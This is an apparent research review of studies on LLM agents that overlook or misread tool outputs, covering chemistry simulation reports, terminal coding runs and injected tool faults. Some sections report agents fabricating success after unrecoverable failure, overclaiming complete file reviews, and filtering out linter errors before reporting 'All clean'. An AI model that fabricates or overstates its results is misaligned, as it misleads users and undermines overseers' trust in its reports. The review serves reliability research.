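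PHREEQC writes its results to a report, which can run to hundreds of thousands of characters. In one condition, the harness pasted the report into the context, cutting the middle out of any report longer than 100,000 characters. In another, it saved the report as a file and returned a table of contents, so the agent had to open the sections it wanted. The agent could also set PHREEQC to write chosen values to a second file, with more digits than the report gave.

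PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could re-run all 11,007 simulations that the agents had ordered. They also searched every result the agents had received. For questions with a numerical answer, this let them measure three rates without a human or model judge:

- Build, p, is the share of runs in which the agent's simulations produced the correct value.
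- Exposure, s, is the share of those runs in which the value appeared in a result that the agent received.
- Closure, c, is the share of the exposed runs in which the agent answered with it.

The agent's accuracy is then p·s·c + u, where u is the share of runs in which it answered correctly without seeing the value, for instance by guessing.

| Model | Report delivered as | Report never opened | Build | Exposure | Closure |
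|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Pasted text | 0% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | File | 53.0% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Pasted text | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | File | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Pasted text | 0% | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | File | 41.8% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | File | 10.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

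GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 produced the correct value about equally often in both conditions, but gave it as their answer less often when the report was a file. For GPT-5.2, p·s·c fell from 60% to 47%.

The agents missed these answers because they read their own output files instead of the report. In one question, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was one of the options. GPT-5.1 never opened the report. Its own file contained 2.75065, and it chose 2.750, cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding. When rounding led to the right option and cutting off digits led to a wrong one, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option 26 times out of 35, GPT-5.1 19 times out of 27 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once out of 35. These errors count here as misreading an observation. The agents did not ignore the report's contents, because those never entered their context.

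GPT-5.1's overall accuracy was 11.3 percentage points lower with the file than with pasted text (95% confidence interval, 4.9 to 18.0), and GPT-5.2's was 7.9 points lower (0.9 to 14.9). To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues took 131 questions and stopped GPT-5.2 after its first successful simulation on each. They then continued each run three times with pasted text and three times with the file, using the same prompt. GPT-5.2 answered 71.2% correctly with pasted text and 61.8% with the file.

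For GPT-5.4, the pooled difference in accuracy was only 0.2 points, although exposure and closure both fell. The model happened to produce the correct value more often when the report was a file, which would have hidden the loss from a developer who compared only the final scores.

### Telling the agent what to read

Zhang and colleagues then tried two instructions. In one, they explained how to round and told the agents not to cut off digits. This did not help, and GPT-5.2 still chose the wrong option in 17 of 25 such cases. In the other, they named the report as the authoritative source and told the agents to copy the value exactly as printed there and not to answer from their own files. The three GPT models then opened the report almost every time, and their closure rose to about 99%. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 81.6%. Pasting in every report that fit and saving only longer ones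 as files also helped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, without extra instructions.

The researchers conclude that the loss comes from which file the agents answer from. That explains most of GPT-5.2's loss, but having the report in the context may not always be enough. In 12 runs, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 had received both the report's value and a longer one that led to a wrong option if cut short, and they answered correctly in only three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in 32 of 33 such runs. The instruction may therefore have worked partly by telling the agents which version to prefer, and not only by making them open the report.

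How much accuracy an agent loses by not opening the report also depends on the questions, whose options often differ only in the last digit. In a version that had no options and accepted answers within a small tolerance, GPT-5.4 left the report unopened on 97 of 145 questions. It answered 57% of those correctly, compared with 65% of the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. In ordinary use, an agent's habit of reading its own output might reduce its accuracy only slightly.

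### ACCORD: checking the evidence before each action

An agent that acts on the world, for example by placing an order, can do harm if it overlooks a result. In *ACCORD*, Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026) first examined how often overlooked results contribute to failure. They took 30 failed runs by a ReAct agent with GPT-5-mini on AppWorld and another 30 on ALFWorld, the household game. They separated runs in which the agent had not obtained the information it needed ("incomplete") from runs in which it had the information but acted against it ("overlooked").

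| Main cause of failure | AppWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Incomplete | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Other | 30.0% | 6.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 labelled the AppWorld runs, choosing among seven causes. These included faulty reasoning and a misunderstood task, so "overlooked" has a fairly narrow meaning there. With ten cases out of 30, the true share could be from about 17% to 53%.

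The ALFWorld figure is less informative because a script labelled those runs by how far the agent got. It counted information as overlooked if the agent had seen the required objects but failed to pick one up, clean or heat it, or put it in the right place. The script had no category for faulty reasoning, and it would give the same label to an agent that forgot to clean a knife and one that planned badly or ran out of steps.

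ACCORD adds a second model call, the grounding agent, between the main agent's decision and its execution. Suppose a user asks for the items on an emailed checklist, and the shopping cart already contains three other items. The main agent proposes to order everything in the cart. The harness pauses this action because it would change something. On AppWorld, the harness identifies such actions by the type of request. The grounding agent then receives the proposed action, the task and the trajectory.

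It first looks for relevant evidence already in the trajectory, such as the text of the checklist. If something is missing, such as the contents of the cart, it uses read-only calls to look it up. It then approves or rejects the order. If it approves, the harness runs the action. If it rejects, the harness removes the proposal from the history, adds the conflicting evidence and has the main agent propose another action. The main agent can then remove the extra items before ordering.

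The grounding agent has to approve an action if it can't tell whether the action is correct, and the harness limits the number of rejections, so some errors can still get through. In ALFWorld, the grounding agent describes the current state before each action instead of approving or rejecting the action. The description includes what the main agent is carrying and which objects it has seen, and the main agent chooses again with this description in its context.

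ACCORD also adds two instructions to the main agent's prompt: to inspect actual content instead of guessing values, and to explore the environment before acting. The table gives the share of AppWorld tasks that GPT-5-mini completed with different parts of the method.

| Configuration | Normal tasks | Challenge tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| With instruction to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
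| With instruction to explore first | 61.9% | Not tested |
| With both instructions | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Full ACCORD | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The full method gained 20.6 points on the challenge tasks, and the two instructions alone gained 18.4. On the normal tasks, the full method gained 14.3 points and the instructions alone gained 8.3. Jiang and colleagues present the check before each action as the core of their method, and it did help, but the simpler change to the prompt accounts for most of the improvement. The instruction to explore did not help by itself. The researchers suggest that an agent that explores only at the start doesn't yet know what it will need, and that by the time it acts, the relevant facts are many steps back.

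Stronger models also improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 73.4% to 84.2% on the challenge tasks. In ALFWorld, each of three models solved eight more of the 109 tasks. A gain of that size could be chance for any one model, but chance is a less likely explanation for all three. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises its own proposed action, made GPT-5-mini slightly worse on AppWorld and led to nine fewer solved tasks in ALFWorld. According to Jiang and colleagues, the model often rejected good actions because of mistaken, unchecked assumptions about the environment.

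With ACCORD, GPT-5-mini made 40.2 read calls before its tenth change to a normal AppWorld task's environment, compared with 24.3 without ACCORD. It may have succeeded mainly because it gathered more information, which addresses the incomplete cases, so these gains don't show that agents overlooked less of what they had read. Labelling the remaining failures by the same rubric would help to separate the two effects. The extra calls also make each task more expensive.

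### Attention, routine or length

Jiang and colleagues suspect that agents overlook results that are many steps old or buried in long responses. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In the search agents it studied, observations made up over 85% of the context but received much less attention (the weight the model gives to each part of the text) than the agents' own reasoning, and attention to them fell sharply after a few turns.

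The researchers then replaced all but the five most recent observations with placeholders, leaving error messages in place. This masking often improved accuracy. With a good search tool, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy rose from 62.9% to 74.6%, so it can't have been getting much use from the old results. However, the agents could reopen pages, and Qwen3.5-35B made about 54 more tool calls per question, which may account for part of the gain. Masking did little for most of the strongest agents and sometimes hurt them. On GAIA, a set of questions that agents answered using the live web, gpt-oss-120b lost 4.8 points, apparently because it had been using some of the old results.

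How far back the solution was can't explain most of the cases where agents didn't use a planted solution. The judge examined the three turns right after each discovery, when the solution was still one of the latest results, and the reasoning often didn't mention it. Report length doesn't explain the loss in the PHREEQC study either, because the loss was just as large on reports short enough to paste in full.

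Engländer and colleagues propose that training teaches agents fixed routines. In the successful runs used for training, tool outputs nearly always fit the plan, so the model learns to look for what it expects and rarely has to react to a surprise. The editing tool's effect fits this account. Even a model fine-tuned only on command-line runs interacted with fewer of the planted solutions when it had the editor, which suggests a habit from earlier training. But attempts to train the habit away failed, so it is unclear what kind of training would help.

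*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence for routines. The researchers replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a run and allowed the agent to ask for clarification. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld and 94.6% in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. It was far more likely to act when the preceding steps suggested what came next. They also fine-tuned seven models on recorded runs and tested them on tasks changed so that the recorded action was wrong. The models repeated that action more often as training went on. In one case, the model correctly restated that two cellphones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

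During this training, attention to the task description fell while attention to the current observation rose. Agents' failure to use observations is therefore hard to explain by a lack of attention alone. A model can attend closely to an observation to choose the next step in a routine and still not use anything unexpected in it. Attention weights also show only where the model draws information from, not how the model uses it.

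An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same useful fact in short and long outputs, at different distances from the decision, and in places where the agent does or does not expect it. Engländer and colleagues did not test these conditions, though they did vary the file's name, its format, and the number of steps the agent needed to use the solution.

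## Coding agents in a terminal: misread output, ignored errors and false reports of success

The agents that ignored planted solutions could still do their tasks without them. An agent that ignores an error message is usually worse off, because its next steps depend on the step that failed. Coding agents face this risk constantly when they work in a terminal, typing commands and reading the output. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and some print nothing when they fail, so an agent also has to work out what a lack of output means.

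In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues examined 1,794 trajectories from Terminal-Bench (610 successes and 1,184 failures). The runs combined seven models with three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2) on 89 tasks. The benchmark checks only the final state of the machine, so the researchers had to read the trajectories to find out what went wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled the final labels. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83 for root causes and at least 0.94 for the timing of errors, but both started from the same draft, which probably brought their labels closer together.

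### From the decisive error to the first visible sign

The researchers marked three points in each failed run:

- The decisive error is the one that determined the failure, which need not be the first error in the run. Its median position was step 7.
- The loss of recoverability is the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery. The median was about step 12.
- The first visible sign is the first output that reveals the failure. Where there was one, the median was about step 16.

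The median failed run had 27 steps, so agents typically made the decisive error in about the first quarter of the run. The medians for the first two points are five steps apart, but the median gap between them within a run was only one step. In 39.1% of failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

"Unrecoverable" here means only that the agent did not recover. To test whether it still could have, researchers would have to restart the run from that point many times and count how often the agent succeeds. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) uses this approach on 47 failed coding runs with a median length of 75 steps. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run. This supports the finding that failures start early, without relying on an annotator's hindsight. However, the paper covers only tasks that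 the agent solved in a quarter to three quarters of its attempts, and it doesn't confirm that agents usually have just one step in which to recover.

### Two misunderstandings

In one run, a Gemini agent had to create a shared directory at /srv/shared and set its access rules. Its first command used sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, and the terminal printed "sudo: not found", meaning that sudo wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually created the directory inside its home folder, set the access rules there, and checked them without noticing that the location was wrong.

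The output of the agent's second command already contradicted this conclusion. The command was meant to create /srv/shared without sudo and, only if that worked, to add a user group with sudo. The terminal returned an error about sudo, so it must have reached the second part, which means the first part had succeeded. The agent's final check also showed that its home folder was /root, which normally belongs to the administrator, so the agent very likely had full rights from the start.

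In the other run, a GPT-5 agent had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent where it was, but the agent assumed it had worked and wrote every page in the wrong folder. It did not try to add the pages to the repository until step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

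The agent's own command may have hidden the problem. If the search found no repository, the command would have produced a dot, which stands for the current folder. Moving to the current folder succeeds without printing anything, so the exit code, the number a command returns to indicate success or failure, would have indicated success. Printing the current folder's path would have revealed the mistake.

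The researchers say this run became unrecoverable at step 6. The agent failed to recover, but the error message at step 23 was clear, and the published trace doesn't rule out that the agent could still have moved the finished pages into the repository.

### What caused the decisive errors

Each failed run has one root cause, which describes what triggered the decisive error.

| Group | Root cause | Definition | Share of failed runs |
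|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic | False premise | Acts on an unverified assumption | 30.7% |
| Epistemic | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Epistemic | Output misreading | Misinterprets output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Epistemic | Ignored signal | Continues despite contradicting evidence | 4.1% |
| Epistemic | Premature action | Acts before basic verification | 3.7% |
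| Competence | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Competence | Capability limitation | Carries out a reasonable plan incorrectly | 8.8% |
| Environment | Environment blocker | An outside obstacle prevents success | 8.8% |
| Environment | Other | Fits no other category | 0.6% |

Epistemic causes account for 57.9% of failures and competence for 32.8%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that agents fail more often because they misuse available information than because they can't do the task. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because an agent that acts on an unverified assumption may never have looked up the fact it needed, in which case it had no result to misuse.

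The 4.4% figure for output misreading could be too low. The researchers present the sudo run as a typical false premise, but the agent misinterpreted an error message, which is how they define output misreading. By their labels, misread output and ignored signals together caused at least 8.5% of failures. If every false premise also involved a misread or disregarded result, the share would be 39.2%. The true figure is somewhere in between, but the table doesn't show where.

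Epistemic errors were the largest group for all 21 combinations of model and harness, but their share ranged from 44% to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 57% in OpenHands and 80% in Terminus2. Each combination had only about 56 failed runs on average, so some of this variation is due to chance. The harness may also contribute, since it determines what the agent receives after each command.

### Did the failed runs have time to respond?

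Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so making an error did not by itself mean failure. Visible error signals appeared at similar rates in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). But agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs. The 92% must refer only to runs that had a signal, since only 74% of successful runs had one, and the 37% presumably does too.

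This may reflect how responses were counted rather than successful agents paying more attention to errors. A successful run always remains recoverable, so a response at any time counts. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before the run becomes unrecoverable, which happened at a median of about step 12. The first visible sign of failure came at about step 16, so many failed agents may have had nothing to respond to in time.

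The size of this effect depends on how many signals came too late. Suppose 60% of the failed runs with a signal received their first one after the cut-off. All the runs that responded would then be in the remaining 40%, so that group's response rate would be 37 / 40, or 92.5%, the same as for successful runs. The actual share isn't known. The explanation also works only if the 72% includes late signals, and the study doesn't make clear whether it does. A failed run may also have had earlier signals from errors that weren't decisive.

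The number of signals could also affect how many runs contain a response. If every agent had a 37% chance of responding to each signal, independently of the others, an agent with one signal would respond in 37% of runs, and an agent with five or six would respond at least once in about 90% to 94%. Comparing the response rate per signal, over the same number of steps, would remove this problem.

Even a fair comparison wouldn't show that responding to errors causes success. Easy tasks may produce errors that are easy to understand and fix, so an agent would respond to more of them and also succeed more often. Controlling for task difficulty reversed another familiar association, between long runs and failure, in an analysis of 9,374 coding runs reported in *Failure as a Process*. Experiments that plant the same fault with and without a visible error can better separate the effect of responding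 from the effect of task difficulty.

In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 encountered tool errors at comparable rates in successful and failed business software tasks. The paper infers that the agent generally recovers from individual errors and fails for other reasons. However, the rates would also be comparable if the agent recovered from errors in the successful tasks and mishandled them in the failed ones.

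### Rare as a cause, common as a behaviour

Ignored signals were the root cause of only 4.1% of failures, or about 49 runs, yet 63% of the failed runs in the comparison above did not respond to an error signal in time. These figures are compatible because each run has only one root cause. If an agent adopts a false premise at step 2 and then ignores three error messages, the root cause is the false premise, although ignoring the messages prolongs the failure.

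Some agents knew that something had gone wrong but misunderstood what it was. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly repaired the wrong problem after the run had become unrecoverable. These repairs took up 39% of all the steps that failed runs spent after that point. In another 15% of failed runs, the agent mostly repeated the same approach, and in 28% it ran checks that could no longer change the outcome. Successful recoveries took a median of five steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts.

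*FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop software features over several stages, labels failed stages with the reason for the failure and, separately, with whether the agent stopped after dismissing or ignoring a failing test. When an agent claims that a test was already failing before its changes, another label records whether an earlier test run supports the claim. This distinguishes an agent that wrongly dismisses an error from one that correctly sets it aside.

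To measure how often agents mishandle results, one can also label every step. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, did this for 120 trajectories of three agents that fix bugs, 40 from each. They split each trajectory into triples of thought, action and result, and compared each result with the thought that came next. They had no fixed categories at the start and developed these four as they read:

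- In a follow-up, the thought continues logically from the result.
- In a refinement, details in the result make the next thought more specific.
- With no influence, the result doesn't affect the next thought.
- In a misinterpretation, the thought gets the result wrong, for example by declaring a bug fixed after a failed test.

The last two correspond roughly to ignored and misread observations. The table gives their share of all pairs of a result and the thought that follows it.

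| Agent | Outcome | Misinterpretation | No influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | Success | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| RepairAgent | Failure | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| OpenHands | Success | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| OpenHands | Failure | 3.3% | 7.4% |
| AutoCodeRover | Success | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| AutoCodeRover | Failure | 0.0% | 5.7% |

These rates apply to each step, so even low rates add up over a run. OpenHands runs averaged 29 steps. At the agent's overall rates (3.3% and 6.8%), a run of that length would contain about one misinterpreted result and two results that had no influence. A type of error can therefore occur in most runs while causing few of the failures.

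Bouzenia and Pradel write that both problems occur more often in failed runs. Their table supports this for OpenHands, but RepairAgent misinterpreted results slightly more often when it succeeded, and AutoCodeRover's results more often had no influence when it succeeded (8.1%). That 8.1% is only a handful of pairs, because about ten of AutoCodeRover's 40 runs succeeded and its runs averaged only six steps. The difference is clearer for RepairAgent's actions, where results had no influence on the next action in 0.9% of cases in successful runs and 6.5% in failed ones.

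In one RepairAgent run, the harness reported that the agent's last fix was empty, meaning it contained no change. The agent misread "empty" as referring to function arguments and went looking for empty ones to change instead of supplying a fix.

Comparing a result only with the next thought makes the labelling manageable, but it can miss errors or suggest ones that aren't there. A result can seem to have no influence and still matter five steps later. A search that returns nothing useful may deserve no influence, so it wouldn't count as an ignored observation, which has to be relevant. Most importantly, a thought can follow logically from a misreading. In the Git run, the agent set up a branch a few steps after the silent command, which would have been a natural next step if the command had worked. An annotator who saw only the silent result and a thought like that one would probably label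 the pair a follow-up, though the thought rests on the decisive error. Zhao and colleagues could identify the error because they read the whole run, including the message at step 23.

### False reports of success

Some agents presented a run as a success when it could no longer recover. The Terminal-Bench researchers found fabricated success, in which an agent claims results or completion based on fake evidence, in 26% of failed runs. It was the dominant behaviour after the run became unrecoverable in 15%, and in the other cases it accompanied another behaviour, such as a futile repair. In 84% of the cases of fabrication, it began at or after the step where the run became unrecoverable, and the median starting point was that step.

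The researchers conclude that fabrication is a response to unrecoverable failure and not its cause. The timing is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Annotators mark a run as unrecoverable from the point where they see no further correct recovery, and an agent that starts inventing evidence usually stops looking for a real solution. Fabrication and the marked loss of recoverability would therefore coincide even if the agent could still have solved the task but chose to fake a result. Restarting such runs just before the fabrication would show whether a real solution was still possible.

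Agents also make false reports when nothing prevents them from finishing the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context window, and no tool was deliberately broken. A program checked whether at least one line unique to each file had entered the agent's context. This test was lenient, since one line of a long file was enough. A model judge then compared this record with what the agent said about how much it had reviewed.

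The agents missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In these incomplete runs, they claimed a complete review 52.8% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and admitted it 19.6% of the time. Claude Opus 5 gave a misleading report in 59.0% of its incomplete runs and GPT-5.6-luna in 96.2%. Grok 4.6 claimed a complete review in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in 65.9%, so counting only explicit false claims would make it look honest.

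The false reports also hid defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had seen part of every file. Agents in these tasks could have opened the remaining files, so false reports can occur even when the task is possible. But the rates probably don't apply to easier work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections of files large because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour.

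In everyday use, false claims more often exaggerate real work than invent it. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied conversations between developers and their agents. Of 435 sampled reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support. In a second sample, they classified 339 such claims that an agent had admitted or corrected after a user challenged them. Most (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 13.3% misreported observations, including 6.2% that gave the wrong outcome for a check. Users had to notice a problem before it could enter this second sample, so it probably underrepresents errors that are hard to spot.

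One of the misreported checks resembles the silent command in the Git run. An agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The only line left showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent took the absence of errors in the filtered output to mean that there were none, and reported "All clean". A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same line when it has found problems, so the agent had filtered out the evidence it needed.

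### Catching a failure during the run

If decisive errors come early and visible signs come late, a monitor that spots trouble in between could save a run. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as such a monitor. They gave it the beginning of a trajectory, without the outcome, and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. The test used 2,659 excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

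The monitor's alarms were correct 82% of the time. But it detected only 18.2% of unrecoverable runs when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before the run became unrecoverable. Its median lead time was zero, so even when it detected a failure, the alarm usually came too late to prevent it.

The requirements helped most with errors that look normal without them. For example, a monitor that doesn't know where the website belongs can't tell that an agent is writing pages in the wrong folder. Detection of neglected requirements rose from 3% to 22%, and of false premises from 15% to 32%. Detection of environment blockers, which are often visible in the output, rose only from 38% to 42%.

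The task may also be unfair to the monitor, which had to predict whether the agent would recover later, while the annotators knew how each run ended. A monitor might do better on a narrower question, such as whether the last output supports the agent's latest assumption. Checking a finished report against the record is also easier. A detector that Yang, He and colleagues built to do this found 87% of unfaithful claims, but such a check can happen only after the agent has finished its work.

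False alarms would be a smaller concern, since the monitor flagged only 2% to 3% of early excerpts from successful runs. But half of the test runs had failed, and with an agent that rarely fails, a larger share of the alarms would be false even if the monitor worked just as well.

### Newer models

All seven models in the Terminal-Bench study date from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. No pairing of model and harness solved more than 45% of the tasks. Bouzenia and Pradel's RepairAgent used an older model, GPT-3.5. Newer models fail less often on such tasks, and their remaining failures may have different causes.

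*CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs of four newer models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. A separate model, GPT-5.4, labelled each run with the failure mode that contributed most. Verification problems accounted for between 47% and 60% of each model's failures. GPT-5.3-Codex skipped the check or did it incorrectly in 47% of its failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 more often ran a check that was too weak to reveal the problem (36%). An agent may read a passing result from a weak check correctly but still conclude more from it than it shows.

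Agents seem to dismiss failing tests much less often than they rely on weak ones. In *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026), 3.3% of failed runs ended with the agent dismissing failing tests as unreliable or as older than its own changes. In 29.5%, the agent trusted a few simple tests of its own that missed difficult cases. Each run again has a single label, so the 3.3% doesn't show how often agents dismissed a failing test along the way.

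In long runs, these categories can hide failures caused by lost context. Harnesses often shorten a growing context by replacing its earlier parts with a summary, so an agent may appear to ignore an error message that it can no longer see. *Meta-Task* (2026) attributes 47.3% of 146 failed terminal runs to summaries that left out something the agent still needed. Labelling these cases correctly requires a record of what was in the context at each step, which the full trajectory alone does not provide.

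None of these studies measures how often newer agents respond to an error signal in time, so they give no later figure to compare with the 37%. Results from Terminal-Bench may also carry over poorly to other terminal work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) built tasks from recordings of people using a terminal and tested models including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The best model solved 62.5% of the tasks, and scores on them correlated only weakly with scores on Terminal-Bench (r = 0.20).

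## Faults injected into tools: error messages and plausible wrong values

Researchers who break a tool on purpose know in advance whether the agent could have noticed a problem, whereas those who read recorded runs have to work it out afterwards. The harness has the true result and gives the agent a faulty one at a chosen step, so the researchers can count how often the agent carries on as if nothing had happened. They can also run the same task without the fault to see how much of the agent's behaviour the fault caused.

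An explicit error is a tool failure reported by an error message, such as a notice that the request timed out. A silent fault returns a well-formed but wrong result with no error message. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) argued that most tool failures are silent and tested whether language models could detect them. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark for online shopping agents, defines silent faults in the same way, as wrong outputs that fit the tool's declared format and raise no error.

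### One fault per run

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) compared the two kinds of fault in the same tasks. The 24 tasks came from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose tools run as code and keep the effects of the agent's earlier actions. They included managing files, trading shares, booking travel and controlling a vehicle. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning variant and an ordinary one: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two Qwen3 models.

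Each of the 1,920 trials had one of five conditions:

- Timeout: the call returns a timeout error.
- Missing tool: the harness removes a tool and reports that it is unavailable.
- Schema drift: the call fails with an unknown-argument error, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- Silent corruption: the call succeeds, but the harness alters the result, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.
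- No fault.

Each fault occurred once, and the agent could then try again, though retrying could not help if the tool was missing. Corruption changed only what the agent read, so the files and accounts behind the tool stayed correct. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made a call that would trigger the fault, leaving 1,694.

A model judge then read the affected call, its result and what the agent said next, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

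| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three explicit errors, compared with 58.8% for corruption. Timeouts and corruption are the fairest comparison because both typically occurred at the second step. The corruption figure is imprecise (95% confidence interval, 45.7% to 71.2%) because there were only 24 tasks.

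An agent can notice that a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity, or that a list has become shorter. But a share price that is 30% too high may look normal even to a careful agent, whereas an error message is always visible. The gap of 32.5 points therefore reflects both how little information some silent faults give and how agents handle the information they have.

### Problems reported when nothing was wrong

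The 26.8% baseline comes from fault-free trials, in which the judge looked at a call halfway through the run. It covers only the 306 trials where that call succeeded. Kraishan excluded trials where the call returned a genuine error, such as a failed login. Agents acknowledged those errors 90% of the time. In the baseline trials, some agents may have mentioned a real obstacle that a successful call revealed, and the judge may have misread other remarks as complaints.

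This baseline makes the result for silent faults look worse. Suppose agents would have reported some problem in 26.8% of the corruption trials anyway, independently of the corruption. The share of the remaining trials in which they reacted to the corruption would then be

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) = 0.44.

The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. Both are rough estimates, partly because most injected faults came earlier in the run than the calls used for the baseline.

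To check the judge, Kraishan labelled 100 trials by hand without seeing its labels. On the 92 trials with both labels, the two agreed 85.9% of the time (kappa 0.69). A finer scheme, which separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it and explained it away, reached a kappa of only 0.47, so Kraishan dropped it. The judge was not given each trial's condition, but an error message in the result would often have revealed it.

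### Recovery compared with ordinary variation

Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if every field of the environment's final state matched the state the same model had reached on the same task without a fault. Comparing against the benchmark's official solution would have penalised models for tasks they couldn't do even without a fault.

Even without faults, however, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. This rate ranged from 41.7% for three of the models to 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended thinking. The 59.6% for timeouts is within this ordinary variation, so it doesn't mean that timeouts ruined 40% of the runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate.

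Corruption also seems to have done little damage, but the measure covers only changes to the environment, not what the agent told the user. If an agent reads a wrong bank balance and reports it to the user, the environment stays the same, so the trial can still count as recovered.

Agents recovered in 55.6% of trials when they treated the result as a problem and in 55.7% when they did not. This comparison is misleading because agents often missed corruption, which rarely altered the final state. Among trials with the same type of fault, the odds of recovery were 1.51 times as high when the agent had noticed the problem. After Kraishan also accounted for the model, the ratio fell to 1.29, which could be due to chance (p = 0.098).

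### Reasoning variants noticed less and changed course more

Kraishan paired each reasoning variant with its ordinary counterpart on the same task and fault. Across 450 pairs, the reasoning variants treated the faulty tool result as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery rates differed by 2.4 points, which is compatible with no difference. The Qwen models differed most, with the reasoning variant treating the result as a problem 16.6 points less often and changing its next action 17.8 points more often.

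Kraishan suggests that extra reasoning helps a model more with finding another course of action than with checking a returned value, but the study's measures of both behaviours allow other explanations. The study counted an agent as not noticing a fault if it noticed but didn't say so, and a reasoning model may be more likely to leave its doubts out of its message. In the search experiments described earlier, one reasoning model often noted a conflict but almost never warned the user.

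An agent also counted as having changed its plan if its next action differed from the affected one. This definition would include an agent that missed a corrupted result and moved on to the next step, but exclude one that sensibly repeated a call after a timeout. The 10.4 points are therefore weak evidence that reasoning models adapt better.

### A warning that helped and an instruction that did not

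In 480 of the 1,920 trials, Kraishan told the two Claude variants to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Detection rose by 0.6 percentage points for the ordinary variant and 2.5 for the reasoning variant, and either change could be due to chance. Detection of corrupted values fell from 60.6% to 59.6%.

This seems to conflict with earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who gave models a deliberately faulty calculator and also tested them on planning for a simulated household robot or similar agent. According to Kraishan, the models often accepted wrong outputs, but a short warning in the prompt helped them detect the errors.

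Kraishan's explanation is that the models in the 2024 study only had to accept or reject a single output, while the later agents had to notice the fault mid-task. The tools probably mattered too, since a model can check a calculator's sum itself but not a bank balance. The wording may also have contributed, since a warning that a tool can be wrong gives the model new information, but an instruction to check doesn't specify what to look for. The 2026 result covers one instruction and one pair of models, so other warnings might still work in longer tasks.

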